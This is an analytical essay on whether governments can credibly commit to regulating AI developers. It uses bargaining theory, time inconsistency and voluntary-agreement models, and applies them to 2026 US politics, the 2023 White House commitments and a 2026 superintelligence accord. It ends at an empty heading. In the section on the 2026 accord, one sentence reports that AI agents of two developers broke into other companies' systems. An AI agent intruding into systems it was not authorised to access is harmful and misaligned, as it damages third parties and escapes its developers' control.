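# Can governments credibly commit to regulating AI developers? Elections, legislatures and ratification

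## What a government commitment to AI rules is, and why it can fail

Much of AI regulation consists of statements about what a government will do later. A minister might announce that developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, will have to pass safety tests from next year. A president might assure the same companies that nobody will slow them down. Developers, voters and other governments have to act before they know whether the government will keep its word. Developers decide how much to spend on testing and how soon to release a model, voters choose whom to support, and other governments decide whether to accept limits of their own.

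A US developer planning a model for 2027 cannot tell from the political announcements of late 2026 what law it will face. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. It rests largely on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In November the opposition Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and their Senate leader's office promised an ambitious AI agenda from January, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But AP found no consensus in Congress on what a bill should contain, and Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

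Two bodies of theory help explain what it should expect. One came from the study of bargaining, the other from the study of monetary and tax policy. Neither was developed with AI in mind, so the applications to AI rules below are analogies, some of them loose.

### Promises, threats and the people who hear them

A commitment is a promise or threat of future action that a government makes to change what others do now. It is credible when they expect the government to follow through because it will have reason to when the time comes, not just because it was sincere when it made the announcement.

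Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats to do what the threatener would do anyway (such as a shop matching a rival's price cut) from threats to do something the threatener would rather not do, before or after the event. Most threats to punish a large developer probably belong to the second group, since blocking a popular model hurts its users as well as its maker. A promise, in Schelling's account, is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. The recipient of a promise may release the government from it, but a threat is worthless if its target can do the same, because the target always would. A third party (a court, a legislature or an electorate) therefore has to hold the government to its threat.

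Rules are meant to influence developers, who look ahead and react to an election well before any new law arrives. Governments also answer to voters. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, told his party's leaders that they had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. Voters can see whether a bill passes, but they can hardly see whether an agency reads the safety reports that the new law requires. A government can therefore satisfy them with a law that developers expect nobody to enforce.

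Foreign governments look at a country's record when judging its promises. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, lists the agreements that Trump left or moved to leave in his first term, including the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies Treaty on military observation flights. The record on AI is mixed in other countries too. Britain kept delaying its AI bill, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A government considering burdensome limits on its own developers in return for American or European limits has reason to discount such promises.

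### Time inconsistency

Governments can break commitments even when their politicians are neither weak nor dishonest. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a competent, well-informed government devoted to its citizens' welfare still fails to reach the best outcome if it picks the best action afresh at each moment.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, sets out the argument using only two periods. In the first period, people make decisions that depend on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, no policy can change those decisions, so the government chooses its policy without regard to how people's expectations of it influenced them. People foresee this and act accordingly. This problem is called time inconsistency, meaning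 that the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted on it.

In symbols, let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in the two periods, and π₂ the policy of the second period. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government able to bind itself beforehand would add one more term to the left-hand side:

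(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor measures how far the expected policy changes earlier behaviour, and the bracket measures how much that behaviour matters for welfare. If either is zero, the two plans are the same and there is no commitment problem. This is unlikely for AI rules, because they are meant to change what developers do before a dangerous model exists.

Kydland and Prescott illustrate the result with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there. But once houses stand on it, dams and levees are worth their cost. Everyone knows the government will then build them, so people build houses, and the army engineers follow with the levees. A developer whose model already runs in hospitals, banks and ministries is in a similar position to the householders. The government may have said it would withdraw any model released without safety tests,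 but withdrawing the developer's model would now harm the people who rely on it.

Koonin (2026) argues more broadly in *Regulating AI Development* that doctors, farmers, programmers and others who gain from AI form too large a constituency for any administration to restrain development indefinitely. He also argues that the public objects to the uses of AI far more than to its development. Events since June have weakened the second claim. By December, AP was reporting a Senate proposal to ban superintelligence permanently and a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. This pressure may not last, but waiving a rule is no longer obviously the popular choice.

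The flood-plain comparison has two further weaknesses. An AI model that causes visible harm may make enforcement more attractive than it looked beforehand, whereas a flood plain does not become more frightening after people settle on it. Kydland and Prescott also assume a single agreed objective, but control of AI policy passes between parties that want different things. A commitment can therefore fail because a government's incentives change or because another government takes over.

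### Tying one's own hands

The standard remedy, described in Schelling's essay, which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is to make one of your own options worse. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000, the seller knows it, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Firmly stating that price achieves nothing, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose money by paying more, and the seller can see that, so the seller does best to accept $16,000. Schelling saw the same device in diplomacy, where American negotiators hold a firmer position when a statute limits what they may concede and Congress will plainly not meet in time to change it.

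Schelling warned that the seller may pay the third person to cancel the bet. He also warned that vague terms weaken a threat, because both sides will want to read them generously when it is time to carry it out. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid said that it would reward countries with sound policies and penalise the others, but it had set no base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it did. A law that requires developers to take "reasonable" precautions, and lets an agency decide afterwards what was reasonable, has a similar defect. Schelling also thought that a series of small penalties is more convincing than one enormous penalty. By that logic, the threat of a fine for each missing safety report is more believable than the threat of closing a company.

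### The enforce-or-waive game

A small game combines these ideas. A government has announced a safety rule, and the developer moves first by choosing whether to comply. If it does not, the government either enforces the rule or waives it. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

| Developer's choice | Government's choice | Government gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
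| Complies | none needed | 4 | 2 |
| Does not comply | Enforces | 1 | −1 |
| Does not comply | Waives | 2 | 3 |

Backward induction solves such a game from its last move. If the developer has not complied, enforcing gives the government 1 and waiving gives it 2, so it waives. The developer can work this out in advance, so it ignores the rule and gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by complying. The government ends up with 2, although it would have had 4 if the developer had believed the threat to enforce.

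Now suppose backing down lowers the government's payoff by c, because it loses votes, a court case, or the respect of other companies it regulates. Waiving is then worth 2 − c and enforcing is worth 1, so the government prefers to enforce whenever c is greater than 1. If c = 1.5, for instance, waiving is worth only 0.5. The developer now faces −1 if it refuses, so it complies. The government gets its 4 without losing c, because it never has to back down.

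This is risky because the developer may misjudge the government or be unable to comply in time. A government with c = 1.5 then has to enforce and gets a payoff of 1, whereas a government that was not bound would have waived and got 2.

The developer does not need to be certain of enforcement to comply. If it puts the probability of enforcement at p and cares only about its average payoff, refusing is worth −p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 4p. Complying is better once p exceeds one quarter. Even that seemingly low threshold may be hard to reach, because several things have to go right before a rule binds anyone.

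### Three points of failure

The legislature may never adopt the rule. Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September 2026, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The opinion piece *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes earlier bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data, all of which failed despite support in both parties.

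A government may also adopt a rule and not apply it. American export controls on advanced chips suggest how hard this is to judge from outside. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling, until the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put the company on its list of restricted firms only on 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers complained the department had acted late and that the department replied it had followed proper procedure, a dispute the dates alone cannot settle.

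Finally, a government may reverse a rule in force, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

To bind a developer, a rule must be adopted, then applied, and then survive long enough to matter, so the chances of the three steps multiply. Suppose a developer with the payoffs above gives each step a 60% chance if the previous ones succeed. The rule then has about a 22% chance of binding it (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is below the 25% at which complying becomes worthwhile. At 70% for each step, the chance is about 34%, and the developer complies. These numbers are again only illustrations, but they show how a threat can fail even when every step is more likely than not.

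### How the United States and the European Union make law

An American federal law needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the president's signature. If the president refuses to sign (a veto), Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both chambers. Opponents in the Senate can also hold up most bills by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. By Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats will have 56 senators, four too few to end a filibuster and eleven too few to override a veto.

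The filibuster is only a Senate rule, and a majority can abolish it. In the summer of 2026, Trump pressed Republican senators to drop it, as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported, and Democrats are now considering changes. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that Trump's veto could leave even a sweeping reform without effect until 2029.

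Each of the fifty states can pass its own AI laws unless federal law overrides them (preemption). California and New York have already passed laws on frontier developers, and Koonin counts about 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026.

The European Union's executive, the Commission, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must then agree on the same text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A regulation such as the AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to pass its own law. No single officeholder has a veto like the American president's. Repealing a law follows the same process, again starting with a Commission proposal.

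### Which instruments are hard to make, and which are hard to undo

A restrictive measure is a rule that can stop, delay or add cost to the training or release of a model. It can take several legal forms. The list below orders the US forms from easiest to hardest to make.

| Instrument | To make it | To undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs | Any later president signs |
| Agency rule | An agency with powers from Congress publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons | The agency repeats the process and defends the change in court |
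| Statute | Both chambers and the president, in practice with 60 senators | The same again |
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president gives notice and withdraws |

When ranked by how hard they are to undo, statutes move above treaties, and executive orders stay at the bottom. Executive orders changed American AI policy several times within three years. Koonin traces the changes from the 2023 order, through its rescission, to a December 2025 order against state AI laws and a June 2026 order that set up voluntary model evaluations and ruled out mandatory licensing. Treaties are harder to undo, but the first Trump administration withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which had the Senate's consent, without asking the Senate again. Leaving a treaty may do serious diplomatic harm, but the domestic procedure is short. A statute passed to carry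 out the treaty would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

The instrument that best survives a change of government is also among the least likely to be adopted. A president who wants quick results will choose an executive order, and developers will know that it is easy to cancel. Agency rules lie in between, if Congress has given an agency the power to write them.

### The promise not to regulate

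Governments also make the opposite commitment, to leave developers alone, and investors have the same reasons to doubt it. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of how English institutions limited the Crown in the seventeenth century, argues that the more likely a ruler is to alter property rights for his own benefit, the lower the expected return on investment and the weaker the incentive to invest. Kydland and Prescott had earlier pointed out that a government wants to promise patent protection before an invention exists, but that once it exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient. Similarly, a government may offer light rules to attract investment in a data centre. Once it is built, its owner cannot move it elsewhere, so the government risks losing much less investment by imposing new duties or taxes.

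The obstacles that weaken a threat to regulate make a promise not to regulate more credible. With Trump's veto in place until January 2029, and probably the filibuster as well, an investor can be fairly confident that no federal AI law will pass over the president's objection. But states can still regulate AI. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws, and according to AP, its members still disagreed about preemption in December 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. Many Democratic candidates had campaigned on limits to data centres and digital surveillance.

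## The threat of legislation and voluntary safety commitments

The veto and the filibuster reassure investors, but they also weaken officials who want developers to adopt safety measures voluntarily. A company has less reason to make a burdensome promise if it expects that refusing won't lead to a law. Economists worked out this relationship for polluting firms in the 1990s, and most of the models below come from that work. The analogy to AI is imperfect because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions but have no comparable way to measure the risk from an AI model. Two of the models below, one by Han and colleagues and one by Laufer and colleagues, were built for AI.

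### The price of avoiding a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a firm negotiating an agreement when a law might be passed if they fail. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of refusing it. Suppose a law would cost an AI developer 100, and the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of passing. The expected cost of refusing is then 30, so the developer will accept voluntary safety measures costing up to 30, even if it doesn't care about safety. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it will accept measures costing only up to 10.

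The government has a limit too, because it will not sign away a possible law for something worth less. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write out both limits. Let q be the level of effort, C(q) its cost to the firm, U(q) its net value to society, q* the level that a law would require, and p the chance that the law passes. If the firm has done nothing beforehand, an agreement must satisfy

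C(q) ≤ p · C(q*) for the firm, and

U(q) ≥ p · U(q*) − γ(p) for the regulator,

where γ(p) is what it costs the regulator to push the bill through.

For illustration, let effort q cost the developer q² and be worth 20q − q² to society after that cost, with a law that requires q = 10. The law then costs the developer 100, as before. Leaving out γ, the limits look like this, measured by the developer's costs:

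| Chance of a law | Least the government accepts | Most the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 30 |
| 60% | 13.5 | 60 |

Both sides prefer any agreement between the two limits to waiting for the legislature, and where they settle depends on who makes the offer. If the chance of legislation is 30%, a government that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer asks for effort costing 30, while a developer that can do so offers effort costing 2.7. In this example, who makes the offer therefore matters more than tripling the chance of legislation from 10% to 30%.

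A deal is possible because the first safety measures are cheap and later ones expensive. If a law required ten units of effort and complying cost the developer 100, a 30% chance of that law would, on average, bring three units of effort and cost the developer 30. Three units for certain would cost it only 9. Segerson and Miceli found that with one firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that a stronger threat generally brings more effort. A strong enough threat can bring the level of effort that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed. If a voluntary agreement let the developer meet the law's standard in its own way, at a cost of 60 instead of 100, it would accept the whole standard at a 60% chance of legislation.

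When several firms could prevent legislation by acting voluntarily, each would like the others to make the effort, and this can prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry threatened with a tax and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part in a voluntary agreement, while the rest avoid the tax without contributing.

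### Acting before the government does

A company can also restrain itself before anyone negotiates with it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat voluntary restraint as a way to deter consumers from lobbying. Firms first choose how far to cut pollution, and consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for further cuts. The more firms cut, the less consumers gain from a campaign, until it is no longer worth organising one.

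Firms use voluntary action to head off consumer lobbying only when organising is neither too hard nor too easy. If it is very hard, consumers would never have lobbied, so firms save their money. If it is easy, firms may find that preventing lobbying costs too much and stop trying. Organising may be getting that easy for AI campaigners, who by December 2026 had a seven-figure campaign and, judging by the September poll, a large sympathetic public. A stronger threat of legislation could then lead firms to do less voluntarily, contrary to the simpler bargaining model.

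The working-paper version, by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), includes a test using American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation covered them. States where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after correcting for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. But membership is only a proxy for the threat of regulation, and the federal government also began requiring public disclosure of releases in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues think disclosure worked by making regulation more likely, but firms may have cut releases just to avoid embarrassment.

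Fleckinger and Glachant are less optimistic about companies that act early. In their model, getting a law passed takes effort, and the regulator makes less effort when there is less left to gain. In the example above, if the developer first spends 4 on visible safety measures that deliver 36% of the law's net benefit, and the government's effort shrinks in proportion to the remaining benefit, the chance of a law drops from 30% to about 19%. The highest total cost the developer will accept, including the 4 already spent, then falls from 30 to about 22. Acting early therefore lowers welfare in their model when a negotiated agreement follows, but raises it when the government can only legislate.

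### Agreements that nobody can enforce

So far a firm that signs an agreement also keeps it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption, since hardly any such agreements are legally binding. The regulator's only punishment is to go to the legislature later. A firm that has promised effort B therefore keeps its word only if

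C(B) ≤ δ · [C(L) + x(L)],

where L is what the eventual law would require, x(L) is what the firm would spend lobbying to soften it, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to future costs. A firm with a low δ may sign without any intention of complying, just to postpone the law.

Without lobbying, the developer facing a 30% chance of a law that costs 100 will honour a promise costing up to 27 if δ is 0.9, but only up to 15 if δ is 0.5. For AI developers, δ is probably towards the lower end of this range, because a year's delay may cover much of a model's commercial life.

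Lobbying weakens the law, which makes even a modest voluntary agreement look good by comparison but also makes the law a milder punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, concludes that non-binding agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Lobbying may be that effective in American AI policy, but companies racing to release models and politicians facing elections every two years probably do discount the future heavily.

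Governments also use voluntary agreements when they cannot threaten legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that programmes offering firms technical help and good publicity may be weak tools, used where political opposition rules out a tax. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, published by Resources, notes that most such programmes cover pollutants for which legislative authority may be hard to get. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen 1997) could not rule out agreements that leave society worse off, although an effective legislative veto reduces the risk. A signed agreement is therefore poor evidence of a strong threat. It is more useful to look at what the companies promised and whether they did it.

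### How companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on major social problems. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

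In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

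The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34%, with eight companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated content, but this overstates the industry's performance because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

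Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The wording was also a problem, because companies were asked to "empower" their trust and safety teams without a definition of what would count. Schelling thought this kind of vagueness would make a threat fail.

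The scores are weak evidence of whether the threat of legislation had any effect, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, every company passed the indicator on reporting capabilities, but they would probably have advertised their capabilities anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

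The study also has only one round of scores, so it cannot show how companies responded as the threat changed. The administration had promised "decisive action" in 2023 without specifying a penalty, and the study's cut-off fell just before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. A second round using the same indicators would show whether performance dropped after the order was rescinded, although competition and technical change could also have changed the scores. Comparing companies that faced different chances of regulation at the same time, as Maxwell and colleagues attempted with American states, would be better still.

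### Penalties only for those who pledge

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues asked whether voluntary pledges work better with a penalty attached. In their model, two developers race for a prize. Working safely costs money, and a developer that works unsafely is faster by a factor s but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

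If that probability is below 1 − 1/s, both developers do better by taking the risk. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe behaviour prevails without intervention. Between these thresholds, they would be better off if both worked safely, but competition pushes them to work unsafely. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), this range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster.

Punishing all unsafe work would help in the middle zone but would also suppress risks worth taking at the low end, and a regulator may not know which zone applies. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to pledge safety, with the pledge taking effect only if both agree. Its rival or an outside institution then slows down a developer that pledges and cheats, but a developer that never pledged goes unpunished. In the simulations, this produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without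 deterring useful risk-taking elsewhere.

The model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster would hurt millions of other people, unsafe work could be unacceptable even when the probability of disaster is far below 33%, and the freedom not to pledge would then be a serious flaw. The scheme also needs someone who can penalize a developer by slowing it down, and the 2023 commitments had no such penalty.

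### Why a developer might ask for a binding rule

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This call seems odd if companies see legislation only as a burden they would make concessions to avoid.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, offer one explanation. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each pays for its own safety work but receives only part of the benefit, because the two share the revenue from the finished product, so both do too little safety work.

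To see what regulation can do in a simple version of the model, suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. These numbers are illustrative, and the example fixes the division of revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it.

| Rule | Final safety | Model maker gets | Adapting company gets |
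|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9; no duty on the maker | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Maker must reach 1; product must reach 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, each company adds half a unit of safety. A weak duty on the adapting company alone lowers final safety below its unregulated level, because the model maker can add nothing, knowing that the other company must reach 0.9 regardless. Duties on both companies make both better off, because each would gladly have done more if it could have relied on the other, and the law provides that assurance.

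Rival developers share a reputation rather than revenue from a joint product. An accident at one company can lead to public anger and harsh legislation against all of them, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others. So each may prefer having a rule for everyone over having no rule. Laufer and colleagues did not model this case, and the argument holds only if the shared damage from an accident is large compared with the advantage of getting ahead.

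The rival explanation is that large companies like rules that hurt their smaller competitors more than themselves. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon notes that economists normally expect firms to use the state to raise their rivals' costs, and Innes and Sam (2008) include this among the motives for voluntary environmental action. Han and colleagues warn that heavy AI regulation could likewise shut out start-ups and leave a few large companies in control. For example, a hypothetical $10 million audit would be trivial for a developer with revenue of $10 billion but ruinous for one with $20 million.

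The details a company supports in a proposed rule can help show whether it wants protection from start-ups or assurance about its main rivals. A company that wants protection has little reason to support an exemption for start-ups, while one that wants assurance should want inspectors to have real access to every large developer, including itself. Campaign spending may also be informative if the company funds candidates who oppose the rules it requests.

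A public call for regulation reveals less than either explanation implies, because a developer risks little by making one when a law is unlikely. If a developer thinks a law that would cost it 100 has a 5% chance of passing, its expected cost is only 5. Asking for the law may barely change that chance while earning public goodwill. OpenAI's request would be more convincing if OpenAI also supported a specific bill that had the votes to pass.

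### The threats behind the promises of 2026

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) describes the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as what actually governs the most capable AI systems, and rates their institutional design the weakest of the six arrangements he compared. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but three decisions in 2026 suggest that little kept such commitments in place.

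In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

By then, no threat of federal legislation backed the original pledge. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws two months earlier, and Anthropic risked its reputation with customers, employees and the public if it changed course, but not a federal penalty. The pledge was also time-inconsistent, as in the flood plain example. It is easy to promise a pause while the dangerous model is years away, but much harder to keep that promise once the model is nearly ready and competitors have one too.

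The new condition concerns competitors, and a company in a close race might have made the same change under a president who favoured regulation. The change therefore doesn't prove that voluntary effort falls when the threat of a law recedes. A company that sets such a condition resembles the conditional players in Han and colleagues' model, who work safely only if the other side has agreed to do so. It could accept a binding rule on all developers while refusing to pause alone.

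Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary model evaluations, went further and explicitly gave up the threat of mandatory licensing. In the bargaining model, this is like a buyer announcing, before he names his price, that he will not walk away. Licensing was still possible, because Congress could legislate and a later president could cancel the order, but a developer deciding whether to submit a model in 2026 had little to fear from refusing.

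Developers might take part for other reasons, such as free expertise or good relations with the government. Environmental regulators have sometimes offered more tangible rewards. Innes and Sam describe an American programme whose members received faster permit reviews and had to report less often. Such rewards can sustain participation without a threat, though a company will do only as much as the reward is worth. The June order is thus closer to Lyon's weak tool than to Segerson and Miceli's bargain.

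Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

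The accord's wording is weak even for a voluntary text. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. The official considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments, which were themselves too vague to score easily. CFIUS also negotiates agreements with companies, but if a company doesn't agree, CFIUS has legal authority to deal with the security risks from its transaction. The law also requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

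The six signatories probably did not face a federal law in the near term, given the stalled Senate talks and Trump's opposition. State laws and the coming elections were more serious concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which made public pressure harder to dismiss. The accord came five weeks before the November vote, so the signatories may have hoped to calm voters before they demanded more, as firms do in Maxwell and colleagues' model. The president had the same motive. The timing is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because the incidents alone might have prompted a response.

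Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the accord reduces pressure for a law, both companies will benefit without signing it. Both were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments, so their not signing doesn't necessarily mean they are careless.

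Judging by the Democrats' plans for January, the accord did not end that pressure. Its text allows for its measures to become laws or regulations over time, which may give the Democrats an opportunity to legislate. A bill requiring external audits and independent board committees would make measures on the signatories' own list mandatory, and a company that has said every developer should have these controls would find it awkward to argue against them.

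## Waiting for evidence while the industry gains political power

Legislators who want binding rules for AI developers may still prefer to wait, because nobody knows which harms will turn out to be serious and a rule written too early may address the wrong one. A government may therefore sincerely promise to regulate once the evidence is in. By then, it may still want to regulate but no longer have the votes. This differs from the flood-plain example, where the government could still have refused to build levees but no longer wanted to.

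Economists have modelled the decision to wait as it applies to AI. They mostly study how fast a society should adopt AI, not how developers should train it, and they assume the government has the power to act.

### How a government learns about harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the case for adopting a new technology slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to let sectors adopt the new technology first where a disaster would do the least damage, and to allow the others to adopt it later.

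The probability μ that a disaster lies ahead falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as none occurs, where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it does lie ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with μ at 20% and λ at 5%, so μ is still about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and 3% after forty. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if the difference is 1.8 points. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and waiting a few years gives up little when the gains keep growing.

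These results depend on the assumption that evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They also require a government to keep its word for decades. The United States holds ten presidential elections in forty years, and companies would have to believe that every winner would keep the restrictions and lift them on schedule. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes levied after a disaster, partly because such taxes may not be credible. By then, companies that can abandon the technology will have done so, and the tax would change nothing.

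*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use AI, and sooner if more people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that using AI for one period brings benefits of 10 but has a 40% chance of doing damage of 30, for an average loss of 2. If that period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can then stop its use, there is also a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the next period, which is worth 6 on average. The total is then 4, so adoption is worthwhile. If the government can't stop it, the average loss of 2 repeats, and the total is −4.

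Gans's case for speed therefore depends on adoption being reversible as well as on learning by use. When adoption is irreversible, he finds that a government optimistic about AI should slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want a little early use to learn from. He accepts that laboratory tests can reveal direct dangers, as they do with medicines, but doubts that they can show how students or social media users will change their behaviour. A summary of his paper, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause makes sense only if regulators can learn about the harms during it.

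Neither assumption fits every harm. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but no test before release will show how millions of AI companions affect family life. A government could reasonably restrict a model until it passes tests for harms like cyberattacks, and still have to watch for harms like those to family life after release.

### What developers know and what they believe

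Developers may already know things that the government is waiting to find out. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) summarises a model from *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Hongyi Li, 2024), in which companies know more about potential harms than the policymaker does. The policymaker has trouble getting them to share this information because they hope to profit from the technology, and more competition in the market makes it harder. One plausible reason is that a company that admits to a danger loses business to rivals that keep quiet.

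*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, preprint) assumes that developers are sincerely more optimistic than society about the risk of harm and that the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Under these assumptions, the usual economic remedy, a tax equal to the harm done, fails. Suppose a model may cause harm of 100, and the public thinks the chance is 20% while the developer thinks it is 5%. The developer expects to pay 5 in tax, so it will release the model if it earns 10, even though the public expects harm of 20. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimistic developers more in advance, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

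Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage solution. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of users during a trial, then either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial, though Anthropic chose that restriction itself.

The regulator in this model makes no binding promise. It does whatever is best after the trial, so developers have every reason to believe it will withdraw a harmful AI system. This assumes that a release can be reversed. If it can't, the trial loses its purpose, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the system at the start, based on its best guess of the benefits and harms.

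### The race between policymakers and the industry

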